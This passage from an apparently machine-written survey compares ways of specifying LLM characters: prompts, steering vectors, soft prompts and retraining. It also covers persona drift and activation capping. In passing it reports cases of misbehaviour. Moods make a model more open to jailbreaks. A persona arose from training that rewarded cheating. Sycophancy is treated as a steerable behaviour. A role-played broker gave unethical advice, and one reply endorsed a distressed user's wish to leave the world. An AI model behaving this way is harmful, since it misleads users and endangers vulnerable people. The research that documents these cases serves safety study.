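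| Retraining on emotional text | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |

The researchers call the second method few-shot prompting, which usually means giving examples. But the five statements, such as "You feel like yelling", describe the angry person without showing how she talks. The result therefore shows that a longer description beats a shorter one, but the comparison did not test example dialogue.

The vector with the highest score made the text unusable, with a coherence of 1.7 out of 5. The best usable vector scored slightly lower than the plain instruction. In three other models, the prompt with five statements scored between 89.5% and 93.9%. A vector scored higher than that prompt only in Llama 3.1 70B, by two points, and fluency fell to 2.5.

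In the fourth row, the model wrote emotional text most of the time but almost never picked the right emotion from the list. Written descriptions tend to produce the opposite mismatch, in which a character claims a trait more readily than it acts on it.

The experiment also shows only how well each medium imposes one mood on every scene, which is easier than giving the model a character. When a dog ran towards the angry version of Llama in one of the invented scenes, the model screamed at it. A person with a character gets angry at some things and not at others, so Maureen might be furious about a cancelled clinic and delighted by the dog.

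Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested the Big Five traits by giving the model a questionnaire, asking what it would do in situations such as losing its keys before an important meeting, and having it write short essays. GPT-4o graded the answers about situations from 1 to 5. A classifier trained on human essays scored the model's essays, though it was right only 61% of the time on human essays it hadn't seen. For each method of setting the traits, they used the widest range that didn't spoil the text.

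Prompts did best across the five traits overall. For extraversion, a vector applied to only a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on the situations and the essays. Retraining did well on the extraversion questionnaire but worse on the situations and essays. For agreeableness, the vector made the model sound warmer but didn't reliably make it promise to help anyone. That would be a serious fault in Maureen, who shows kindness more through actions, such as driving a frightened man to see his surgeon, than through her tone.

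In a second comparison, steering did slightly better than prompting on personality. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used Chen and colleagues' procedure to make vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, and added each vector at layer 15. The competing prompt was one line of the form "You are [persona description]", followed by the question. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

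| Kind of behaviour | Example | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The steered replies had an average relevance of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Their coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. These figures suggest that steering would produce a very extraverted character whose replies are often irrelevant to what people say to her.

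But these two averages cover all trials, with coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient increased, trait scores rose, peaked at a low to moderate value and then fell. Relevance and coherence fell throughout, approaching zero at the top of the range. The average relevance of 44 could result, for example, from an average of 80 over the ten lowest coefficients and 8 over the ten highest. A developer who chose a sensible coefficient would probably get much more relevant replies than the published average suggests.

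The trait scores are harder to interpret because Bas and Novak don't report which coefficients they used to calculate them. Personality traits beat stock characters by almost 24 points in the table, which conflicts with their analysis of the coefficients. In that analysis, stock characters and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier. Stock characters should therefore score higher than personality traits whether the table gives scores at the best coefficient or averages over all of them. This makes steering's 2.9-point advantage on personality weak evidence. Public figures did worst in both analyses, and the 38-point gap is large enough to take more seriously.

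### Forced choice and open text

A direction that tracks a trait accurately can still be a poor way to control it. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for directions for the Big Five personality traits using 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Lady Mary Crawley. Llama 3.3 70B answered a 50-item questionnaire as each character and briefly explained each answer. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations became a description of the character.

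The researchers put the descriptions back into the prompt, asked ten ordinary questions and recorded the activations. Then they used regression to find, for each trait and layer, the direction *w* that best fits

s = w · a + b

where *s* is a trait score and *a* is the average activation of the characters with that score. The procedure uses the whole range of scores, whereas a persona vector compares only two groups. The resulting directions cleanly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait, and they were nearly at right angles to one another.

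To test how well their directions controlled the model, Frising and Balcells had it choose the five statements that fitted it best from a list of ten. Five were extraverted ("I am the life of the party") and five introverted ("I have little to say"). As the coefficient rose, their most reliable direction steadily shifted the choices from one set to the other, one or more whole statements at a time. When they added the description of an extravert to the prompt, steering had no observable effect at any coefficient they tried. They saw very little effect on answers to open questions even without a description, but they judged this by reading the outputs and gave no scores.

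One reason may be that the researchers added the direction only at the last token of the prompt. A forced choice comes immediately after that token, while most of a long answer comes much later. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zhu and Zhu often got lasting effects from steering one token. A description may not always outperform steering so completely. Feng and colleagues steered models that already had a written profile, and a judge usually preferred the result. Until someone runs both set-ups on one model, a developer can't assume that a bluntness vector will add anything to a prompt that already describes Maureen.

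### The right intensity

A developer can set a trait's intensity by asking for "slightly blunt" or "very blunt", or by adjusting a vector's coefficient. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concluded that coefficients give finer control, but their results for prompts depend heavily on the wording. They tested several instructions at five levels of intensity, and a second judge, gpt-oss-20b, labelled the replies. The table gives the share of replies labelled with the intended emotion for two instructions, each followed by five statements.

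| Instruction | Very little | Little | No adverb | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pretend that you are a human experiencing …" | 76.6% | 80.7% | 84.6% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| "Simulate the language and tone of someone feeling …" | 24.4% | 66.0% | 84.6% | 85.5% | 86.1% |

With the first instruction, the model is still recognisably angry about three times in four when asked for very little anger. The second instruction produces a much wider range, though nearly all of it lies below the middle setting.

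These percentages measure how often an emotion was the most prominent one in a reply, not how strong it was. If a quarter of replies count as angry, the character might be mildly irritated throughout, with the judge picking out anger only some of the time, or she might be furious in one reply out of four and calm in the rest.

Five of the researchers therefore compared pairs of outputs themselves and chose the one that expressed the emotion more strongly. In their judgment, raising the coefficient strengthened the emotion more consistently than using a stronger adverb did. In one scene generated with the sadness vector, Carlos notices Dana whispering. At a coefficient of 2, he feels uneasy and a little left out, and at 3.5 he is sad and lonely. At 5, grammatical errors begin to appear, and the whispering "made him feel like I'm all alone".

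A coefficient tuned for one model doesn't carry over to others, even when all the vectors have the same length. The useful range at the best layers was about 3 to 9 in Llama 3.1 70B, 20 to 40 in Qwen3 4B and 1,000 to 1,800 in Gemma 3 4B. A written description can use the word "slightly" with any model, although its effect may vary between models.

Because of the inverted U, a developer also can't rely on the trait score alone, since two coefficients can give the same score but very different replies. If the score rises to 80 and then falls, a developer who wants 60 could stop at a coefficient of 2, where the replies are mild and fluent, or at 9, where half are extreme and the rest are nonsense.

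Prompts tend to overshoot. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked for extraversion with an instruction and five statements, nearly all the answers about situations scored 5 out of 5. Such scores separate extraverts from introverts, but they are too high for a fairly sociable woman who likes an evening in. Models may also have little room to score higher on some traits, as the map of 53 traits showed for qualities such as empathy.

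Most of these experiments test only whether a stronger setting produces more of the trait. Maureen's target of 70 also requires calibration, so that asking for 70 produces 70 and not 95. FATE-5, whose soft prompt takes numerical targets, came within about ten points of them on questionnaires, but it had been trained on questionnaires. Nobody has a scale for conversation on which 70 means the same thing to two judges.

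### The right individual

Marie Curie is a harder target for steering than extraversion is. Steering towards her, or towards a profession such as doctor, scored 40 to 60 points lower than prompting. Bas and Novak attribute this to a vector changing a model's dispositions without supplying knowledge. A vector may make the model sound earnest and scientific, but a prompt containing her name lets it draw on everything it has read about her, including radium and Paris.

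This fits the earlier point that averaging over many answers dilutes any single fact. But Bas and Novak tried only layer 15, and a famous name is about the most efficient prompt possible. The results would be closer for Maureen, because the model can't recall anything about her from her name alone.

Cho and Cheong ran the closest experiment to that comparison, using private individuals. They took 120 people from each of three collections of writing and tried to make a frozen model, Qwen2.5 3B, answer questions as each of the 360 would. One collection consists of posts by people who had labelled themselves with a Myers-Briggs type. This popular test sorts people into 16 types using four either/or axes, such as introvert or extravert. The other two collections are essays and Reddit comments by people with known Big Five scores.

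The comparison covers descriptions, examples and soft prompts. One description was the model's summary of ten of the person's posts, used as the system prompt. Another stated the person's traits, as predicted from their posts. For examples, the researchers put five of the posts into the context. The remaining methods learned a soft prompt of 24 vectors from the person's writing.

Their own method, Personality Latents, first gives each person in a separate training group 128 numbers. A small network, the adapter, turns these into the 24 vectors. Training adjusts both the numbers and the adapter to make that person's posts more probable. At the same time, an encoder learns to predict the 128 numbers from the posts, which gives a first guess for someone new. They can then refine this guess by adjusting only the new person's numbers for 60 steps, which takes about 30 seconds. Two earlier methods,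 PPlug and DEP, also produce soft prompts but don't refine them this way.

The model then answered eight everyday questions that didn't mention personality and twelve interview questions about revealing situations, such as the first ten minutes at a party with only one familiar face. A scorer trained on posts by real people in the training group predicted each person's traits from the model's answers. Most of the figures below are AUCs, where random guessing gives 0.5, but the last column is a correlation, where it gives 0.

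| What the model received | Myers-Briggs, everyday questions | Myers-Briggs, interview | Big Five essays, interview | Big Five Reddit, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined soft prompt | 0.754 | 0.782 | 0.588 | 0.164 |
| Soft prompt from the encoder alone | 0.649 | 0.729 | 0.573 | 0.143 |
| PPlug | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.589 | 0.208 |
| DEP | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.595 | 0.156 |
| Stated traits | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.526 | 0.079 |
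| Summary of ten posts | 0.620 | 0.578 | 0.532 | 0.118 |
| Five posts | 0.592 | 0.656 | 0.567 | 0.104 |
| Another person's soft prompt | 0.499 | 0.468 | 0.513 | 0.034 |
| Nothing | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.487 | −0.006 |

The second-to-last row is the most useful control. A random stranger's soft prompt did not raise the score, so the gain on Myers-Briggs types depends on having the right person's writing, not just on making the model less like an assistant.

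The last two rows also show how noisy the figures are. Neither condition gives the model any information about the person, yet their AUCs range from 0.468 to 0.556. Most differences between methods on the essays are no larger than this range. Only the result for Myers-Briggs types is clear, and those types have weaker scientific support than the Big Five.

The refined soft prompt's lead isn't simply a result of matching style. The encoder and the scorer both used a tool that recognises authors by how they write, but the refined soft prompt also came first when Cho and Cheong scored the same answers with two unrelated text encoders. With one of them, RoBERTa, its lead on the interview shrank, and it scored 0.686 against 0.645 for five posts in the context. The unrefined soft prompt scored 0.611 there, lower than all three prompts in words, so most of the advantage comes from the refinement.

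The refinement also had more evidence. It could draw on all of the person's posts, between 8 and 64, while the examples method had five and the summary ten. Putting 30 posts into the context would be a fairer test of examples against soft prompts.

More fundamentally, this does not test whether the model imitates a particular individual. The scorer recovers only four axes, so it would give full marks to a model that played a typical member of the person's type. Two people of the same type could swap soft prompts without changing the result. A better test would give a reader the model's answers and posts by ten people, and ask which of the ten the model was imitating.

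The 128 numbers contain more than the Myers-Briggs type. None of the ten largest differences between people correlated significantly with any Myers-Briggs axis. The rest might be what makes each person distinctive or the subjects they write about. Cho and Cheong acknowledge that their scorers may partly respond to topic and vocabulary.

They also kept the numbers fixed and trained a new adapter for Llama 3.1 8B. On the Myers-Briggs group, the AUC was 0.592 with the right person's numbers and 0.492 with a stranger's. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.198, so the effect may be tiny. On the introvert-extravert axis, the AUC was higher with the stranger's numbers, at 0.580 against 0.529.

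A developer can't use this method for Maureen until someone has written her posts. But it suggests that if she had left a box of letters, a soft prompt trained on them might capture more of what is in them than a one-paragraph summary would.

### Unwanted change

When Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a joyful mood, it refused fewer forbidden requests and was more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. This happened whether a prompt or a vector set the mood, so the effect seems to come from the mood rather than the medium. Angry versions were ruder but leaked less private information, perhaps because they gave shorter answers and refused more often. Under either emotion, the model was less likely to correct a false claim in a question.

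Changing the model's personality also had side effects. Steering it towards agreeableness made it agree with more stereotypes. A prompt for openness made it more careful about privacy, and a prompt for extraversion improved its performance on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Most of these effects would be hard to guess from the trait's name, so a developer who makes Maureen kinder should check whether she still tells a user that his home remedy is useless.

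Changes in values matter more than most other side effects. Berczi, Kim and colleagues designed *Personascope* to measure them separately from changes in identity, with a score from 0 to 1 for each. The identity score measures whether the model speaks as the character and keeps doing so under pressure, such as when a user asks it to drop any role and say who it really is. The value score mainly measures whether the model gives harmful help or expresses harmful attitudes.

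As the Voldemort replies about journalists showed, examples changed only GPT-4.1's identity, whereas a system prompt changed its values too. The researchers also retrained GPT-4.1 to be Voldemort and, separately, Stalin. For both characters, a two-sentence system prompt matched or beat retraining on every measure of identity, though retraining produced larger changes on some measures of values. The researchers found no combination of model, character and method that changed the model's values a lot but left its old identity in place.

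Models often adopted a persona deeply without becoming harmful. A model playing Marie Curie adopted her identity deeply and showed no drift towards harm. The same happened with Thor, a persona that some models had taken on by themselves after training on a task that rewarded cheating. A model prompted to bring this persona back gave its name as Thor in all eight conversations but refused all 40 harmful requests. It scored 75 out of 100 on a set of alignment questions, compared with 28 for the most deeply adopted Voldemort persona.

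Models also differed in how fully they adopted the character. A system prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B an identity score of 0.96, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. When asked who it was, Claude mostly kept talking like an assistant and rarely refused to answer.

Whether a change in values is unwanted depends on the target. A novelist who asks for Voldemort doesn't want a well-behaved assistant with his name, but a company might consider that result ideal. A high identity score isn't always desirable either, since many developers would want Maureen to admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asks. Five of the six parts of the value score concern refusals and alignment, so Curie's politics or how readily she guesses, for example, could have changed despite her near-zero drift.

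Which characters are dangerous can also depend on the medium. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a persona's safety ranking can reverse between prompting and steering.

### Judges and tuning

Nearly all of these scores come from other language models, and the choice of judge can change the outcome. Banayeeanzade and colleagues planned to keep only methods that scored at least 4 out of 5 for fluency. The strongest prompt with five statements scored 4.6 with GPT-4o as judge but 3.6 with gpt-oss-20b, and the vector at two middle layers scored 4.3 and 3.2. Both would have failed the original cut-off with gpt-oss-20b, so the researchers lowered it to 2.5 for that judge.

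The two judges agreed closely on which emotion a text expressed but disagreed on its quality. The quality judgement determines how high an experimenter can set a vector's coefficient before the text counts as broken, so a lenient judge gives steering an advantage.

Judges may also score caricatures too highly. Bas and Novak warn that a model asked to rate how well a reply shows a trait may give higher scores when the trait is easier to spot. A Maureen who insults everyone would then score higher for bluntness than one who says "No. Get it seen today." To catch this, a judge would need to compare replies with samples of the real Maureen and mark down too much bluntness as well as too little.

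Human raters help, but the five in the emotion study were members of the research team. They ranked the methods in broadly the same order as GPT-4o, with smaller gaps between the methods. In *Personascope*, GPT-4.1 was both the main test subject and the judge. Berczi and colleagues checked the comparison of the Voldemorts with a second judge, and the result held. The wording of their questions mattered more than the choice of judge. When they replaced a leading question with an open one, Voldemort explained away his modern knowledge in character 55% of the time, down from 94%.

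Unequal effort across the media is at least as serious a problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried 19 vectors at the same two layers with the same coefficient, changing only the data and the way they built the vector. The share of replies with the right emotion ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%, so testing a single vector could have made the method look weak or strong. Bas and Novak used one layer for all 50 behaviours, so some of their weak results may be due to the layer rather than the medium. However, their prompts were just as simple, and a developer could have improved those too.

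Searching harder for one medium has the opposite effect. Suppose twenty vectors are equally good, and chance gives their measured scores a standard deviation of two points. The best of the twenty will look about 3.7 points better than it is, on average, which is more than the 2.9 points by which steering beat prompting on personality. Testing the winner again on new questions removes this error. But if the vectors do differ in quality, the medium that got twenty tries is still more likely to have found a good one.

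A fair comparison would give each medium the same number of tries, the same samples of the character and a final test on new questions. It would also show how scores rose with effort, because developers don't all have the same amount of time. In tests by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, a plain one-sentence instruction to be angry worked in 74.6% of replies. The best usable vector scored about the same, but only after a search over layers, data and coefficients.

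## Whether the character holds over time and across contexts

Even a one-sentence instruction can produce the right character in a first reply, but the model may not keep that character. A specification can be stable in one of the following ways without being stable in the others.

| Stability | A test for Maureen | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Over turns | Ask about the infected hand at the start and again after forty messages about roses | Compare the replies, or have judges rate each stretch of the conversation for her traits |
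| Over rewordings | "Can it wait till Monday?" and "Is Monday soon enough?" | Measure the spread of the answers |
| Under pressure | Ask again after the man says his brother-in-law thinks it's fine | Count how often her advice changes |
| Over model versions | Give the same specification to the old model and the new one | Compare their replies to the same questions |

Most research concerns whether a character holds over time, and its gradual loss is called persona drift. *SPASM* (2026) measures this drift by asking a character about its concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again at intervals during it. It converts each answer into a vector that represents the answer's meaning, then calculates the cosine distance between each later vector and the first.

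### Why a description fades

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which two copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to be full of joy. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, and a program scored the answer, for example by how likely it was to be French. In the 200 conversations tested, the models gradually stopped following their own prompts and began to follow their partner's.

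One explanation is that later tokens draw attention away from the description. The weights in an attention head add up to 1, so any weight on new tokens leaves less for old ones. If a head spread its attention evenly, Maureen's 40-token description would get 10% of it in a context of 400 tokens and 1% in a context of 4,000. But in a smaller Llama model, Li and colleagues found that the system prompt's share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Length alone can't explain this, and the other speaker's words seem to matter more than the model's own.

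To counter the decline, Li and colleagues raised the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with *k* between 0 and 1. If *k* is 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the shares of all other tokens shrink. The models then followed their prompts better, though stronger settings lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge. This supports the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because extra attention to an instruction might help even if the drift has another cause. Exemplars and soft prompts are also part of the context, so they should lose attention in the same way, but the experiment tested only written instructions.

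The model's own replies also become examples of how the character talks. Suppose an ideal predictor gives Maureen a probability of 90% and the default assistant 10%, and that, as before, Maureen replies bluntly 80% of the time and the assistant 10%. The next reply is blunt 73% of the time, which raises the probability of Maureen to 99%. The other 27% of the time, her probability falls to 67%, so on average it stays at 90%.

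So an ideal predictor's own replies would lead it to settle on Maureen in some conversations and lose her in others, but she wouldn't fade on average. If she fades steadily, there must be another cause, perhaps that the description loses influence or that the user writes like someone talking to an assistant. Falck and colleagues found that real models also break this averaging rule. A bland reply makes another one more likely, whatever caused the first.

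### How quickly characters fade

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had seven models play people with different degrees of ADHD. Each character talked for 18 turns with a partner who asked simple, neutral questions. At three points the character filled in a questionnaire about its symptoms, and three models rated the conversation so far using the observer's version of the questionnaire. For severe ADHD, the character's own score was 28.2 out of 36 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18, while the observers' score fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The observers' score fell by 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1.

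The models evidently could still use the description when a question called for it, but their ordinary conversation reflected it less. A developer who asked Maureen at message forty whether she was blunt would therefore miss the change.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found a much steeper decline with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because its judges saw only the latest four messages, while the earlier judges rated the whole conversation so far. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The researchers tried to slow the decline by inserting a hidden message before some of the student's replies, either on a fixed schedule or whenever the symptom score had moved too far from its starting value.

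| Hidden message | Timing | First score, out of 54 | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When needed | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | When needed | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Advice on specific behaviours | When needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

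The last column covers only the period after message 8, when the hidden messages could first take effect. By then the untreated characters had already lost roughly eight of the twenty points they would lose in total. Watching for drift worked no better overall than a fixed schedule.

Each hidden message stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over stretches in which the researchers repeated the full description and fell by 5.2 points over the others, which include the steep early decline. Repeating a description therefore seems to help only briefly. Leaving the repeated text in the context might have helped for longer.

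In the most successful method, a separate model compared the student's recent scores on 18 symptoms with the scores at the start, then wrote a few sentences about which symptoms to show more or less. The judges scored the result on the same 18 symptoms, so the method was directly targeting the scores used to evaluate it. It may not have preserved anything else about the student.

It is also unclear how much of the decline is a fault. A real student might describe her worst distractions first and then talk about something else, and neither study included people for comparison. Chat models tend to display whatever their prompt mentions, so some of the early score may have come from exaggeration. Still, these effects would have to be very strong to explain a fall of almost three-quarters.

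### The same questions in a different order

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave open models personality questionnaires in 250 different orders. They turned off random sampling and left earlier questions and answers in the context, so only those earlier turns could change a model's answer to a question. Even in models with more than 400 billion weights, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour.

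Questionnaires are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. If an answer is 4 in nine orders and 5 in the tenth, its standard deviation is already 0.3. In *CAPE* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo kept stable profiles whatever the order, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted significantly.

When Tosato and colleagues reworded the questions, models with at least 50 billion weights were more consistent if they could see their previous answers, but smaller models were much less consistent. *CAPE*, by Sandhan and colleagues, also found that conversation history made answers more consistent, and attributes this to in-context learning. In a large model, then, Maureen's early replies may help to keep her in character, provided they were good.

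Reasoning before answering generally increased the variation. Tosato and colleagues think that models produce a different justification each time, which leads to a different answer. Results can also change when the same test is repeated later. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) tested models on two occasions and found poor agreement between the two sets of results for GPT-4 and Gemini on most questionnaires, but much better agreement for Llama 3.

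### The Assistant Axis

The default assistant character also drifts. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that this happens because post-training never defines the character coherently, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this drift in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions under five system prompts for each of 275 roles. A judge identified the answers in which the model had taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from those answers to get a vector for the role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors varied most.

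In all three models, the main direction ran from figures such as bohemians, bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis by a simple subtraction, which gives roughly the same direction:

axis = mean(default assistant) − mean(fully played roles)

Steering along the axis changed how readily the models took on a role. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and then asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. Steered away from the Assistant, it became Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering base models towards the Assistant made them complete "My job is to" more often with supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, so the Assistant seems to build on helpful human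 characters that the model learned in pretraining.

To find out which conversations cause drift, the researchers had three other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Help with coding or writing kept the tested models close to the Assistant. Conversations that resembled therapy or explored the nature of AI moved all three tested models well away from it. The messages with the strongest effect asked a model to reflect on its own workings, describe its experiences or write in a particular voice, or revealed emotional distress.

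The content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted the change in position since its previous reply poorly (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. The two are hard to separate, though, because a despairing message late in a conversation usually follows several other despairing ones.

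The further a role had taken Qwen from the Assistant, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, but the correlation was only moderate. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

In one of their conversations, a user told Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen further from the Assistant, while requests for practical explanations moved it back. Qwen consistently gave unethical advice earlier in the conversation, but it eventually refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. Drift toward the Assistant is the kind that matters for Maureen, because Maureen's users will mostly ask practical questions, as people do with an assistant.

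### Limiting movement along the axis

To stop the Assistant from drifting, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the activation's position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. Suppose *v* is (1, 0) and τ is 2. The activation (0.5, 3) has a position of 0.5, which is 1.5 below the minimum, so the formula changes the activation to (2, 3). The activation (3, 3) has a position of 3, which is above the minimum, so it stays the same.

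The researchers applied this at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set the minimum near the Assistant's average position. They tested it on prompts that tell a model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. The rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

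They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a distressed user had told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama's reply had endorsed the idea. With capping, the reply identified the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. The replay reused the user's original messages, so it can't show how the conversation would have continued.

This minimum preserves the Assistant's character, so applying it to Maureen, a different character, would probably make her more like a consultant. A developer could instead compute an axis from Maureen's own replies and set a minimum on that, but Lu and colleagues tested only the Assistant's axis.

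### A constant push with varying effects

A persona vector doesn't fade as the conversation grows, because the software adds it again at every token. Its effect can still vary, because the conversation changes the activation it is added to. In the earlier example, adding (3, 0) moved the activation (0.5, 2) to (3.5, 2), just beyond the blunt average of 3. If a long, affectionate conversation has lowered the first number to −2, adding the same vector raises it only to 1, the tactful average. Setting a minimum of 3 for the first number, instead of adding the vector, would give 3 in both cases.

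Bhandari and colleagues cite an evaluation by Tan and colleagues, who found that the effect of steering differed greatly from one input to another and that some concepts moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. An average can hide this. If a bluntness vector raises Maureen's bluntness score by 20 points on 70% of messages and lowers it by 10 on the rest, the average gain is 11 points, even though she is less blunt on 30% of messages than she would have been without the vector.

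Bhandari and colleagues attribute part of the problem to steering every prompt at the same layer, so their method adds a second layer chosen for the current prompt. But the layer where steering changes the output most isn't necessarily the right one, because the steering may be degrading the text. The method also fixes the sign of each vector in advance, using a small set of neutral prompts, so it can't correct a vector that has the opposite of its intended effect on a particular message.

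### Moving a character to another model

A developer can paste a description or a set of exemplars into any chat model. In a separate experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, models playing people with ADHD described a typical workday. The assigned character accounted for 89.5% of the variance in the observers' ratings, and the choice of model for 2.6%. But the same description can produce noticeably different characters in different models. GPT 5.1's character with moderate ADHD scored 18.6, higher than the 16.5 for Llama 3.3 70B's character with severe ADHD. Exemplars may also need adjusting for each model, since some models needed more facts than others before they identified as Hitler.

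A soft prompt can't be moved to a new model this way. Its vectors must be as wide as the new model's embeddings, and even if the widths match, the new model's weights will process the vectors differently. The developer has to train a new soft prompt or learn a mapping from the old one. Cho and Cheong's adapter for a second model was one such mapping, and it may have carried over very little of each person. Maureen's dialogues work with any model, so they are worth keeping after training.

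The procedure for finding persona vectors carries over between models better than the specific vectors and settings do. Lu and colleagues had to compute a separate axis for each model and choose new layers for capping, but the roles fell in a very similar order along each model's main direction, with correlations above 0.92. Finer distinctions were less consistent. Qwen's third direction seemed to run from empathetic roles, such as caregivers, to blunt ones, such as hackers, while Llama's seemed to run from passionate to robotic. Maureen's combination of bluntness and kindness may therefore be harder to produce in some models than in others. A vector may still work after some updates to a model, since an axis from a post-trained model also worked in its base model.

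Further training can also change how a model responds to a description. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a model's answers, for example in mathematics, and training makes correct answers more likely. They measured the effect of personas by dividing a model's accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best, so a score of 1 means that the persona makes no difference. They trained copies of one model in several ways, including RLVR with a random persona added to each problem.

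| Further training | Average accuracy in mathematics | Worst persona ÷ best | Consistency in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| RLVR | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RLVR with personas | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

According to Oh and colleagues, RLVR rewards only the answer, so training favours ways of talking that often lead to correct answers. A small child's way of talking rarely does, so a model may stop talking like a child even when the prompt asks it to. In a comparison of existing models, a judge found Llama 3.1 8B more like a kindergartener than the much larger, RLVR-trained Qwen3 32B in 50.2% of pairs, and less like one in 33.0%.

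Those two models differ in many other ways, and plain RLVR lowered the role-play score only slightly in the controlled experiment, so the evidence that RLVR weakens characters is modest. The gain from adding personas to the training was larger, but the filter doesn't obviously explain that gain, because it should also remove unhelpful styles when personas are added.

### When a character ought to change

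A model playing a kindergartener can get a perfect stability score on this measure while solving competition problems, which makes the character unconvincing. A personality can also be stable but unconvincing, because real people behave differently in different places and company. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured models' traits after placing them in various locations and life events. The traits shifted more in some models than in others, and the paper describes a trade-off between flexibility and stability.

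Some measures of stability allow a character's values to shift between contexts. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play a group of characters in conversations on different topics, then measured each character's values and correlated the scores across topics. If every character becomes more cautious after a conversation about illness, the correlation stays high as long as their order from most to least cautious stays the same. All the models were less stable than people, even by this standard.

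For a single character, a developer has to decide which changes are faithful.

| The man with the infected hand says | A faithful Maureen |
|---|---|
| "My brother-in-law says it's fine." | Keeps her advice |
| "A doctor saw it this morning and gave me antibiotics." | Changes her advice |
| "I'm frightened of hospitals." | Keeps her advice but speaks more gently |

A measure like the one in *SPASM* counts any move away from the first answer as drift, so it would penalise Maureen for listening to the doctor. Requiring a minimum level of bluntness could similarly stop her from softening when the man is frightened. To test her properly, the developer needs both messages that should change her reply and messages that shouldn't, but can't tell which are which from her short description.

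## Whether an auditor can read the specification

The developer at least knows what sort of woman Maureen should be. A hospital deciding whether to let patients talk to her has to work that out from the specification, perhaps with a copy of the model to try it on. Its auditor may find the specification unreadable, or may read it easily but form the wrong expectations from it. Even an auditor who predicts every reply correctly in testing may miss something in the specification that affects only situations the tests didn't cover.

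### Three readers of one document

Writing a description in plain English guarantees only that a person can read it. OpenAI's model spec, for example, is a long public document about how the company's models should behave, and OpenAI trains them to comply with it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests where such documents don't settle how a model should respond. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one request, a user wants to promise a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

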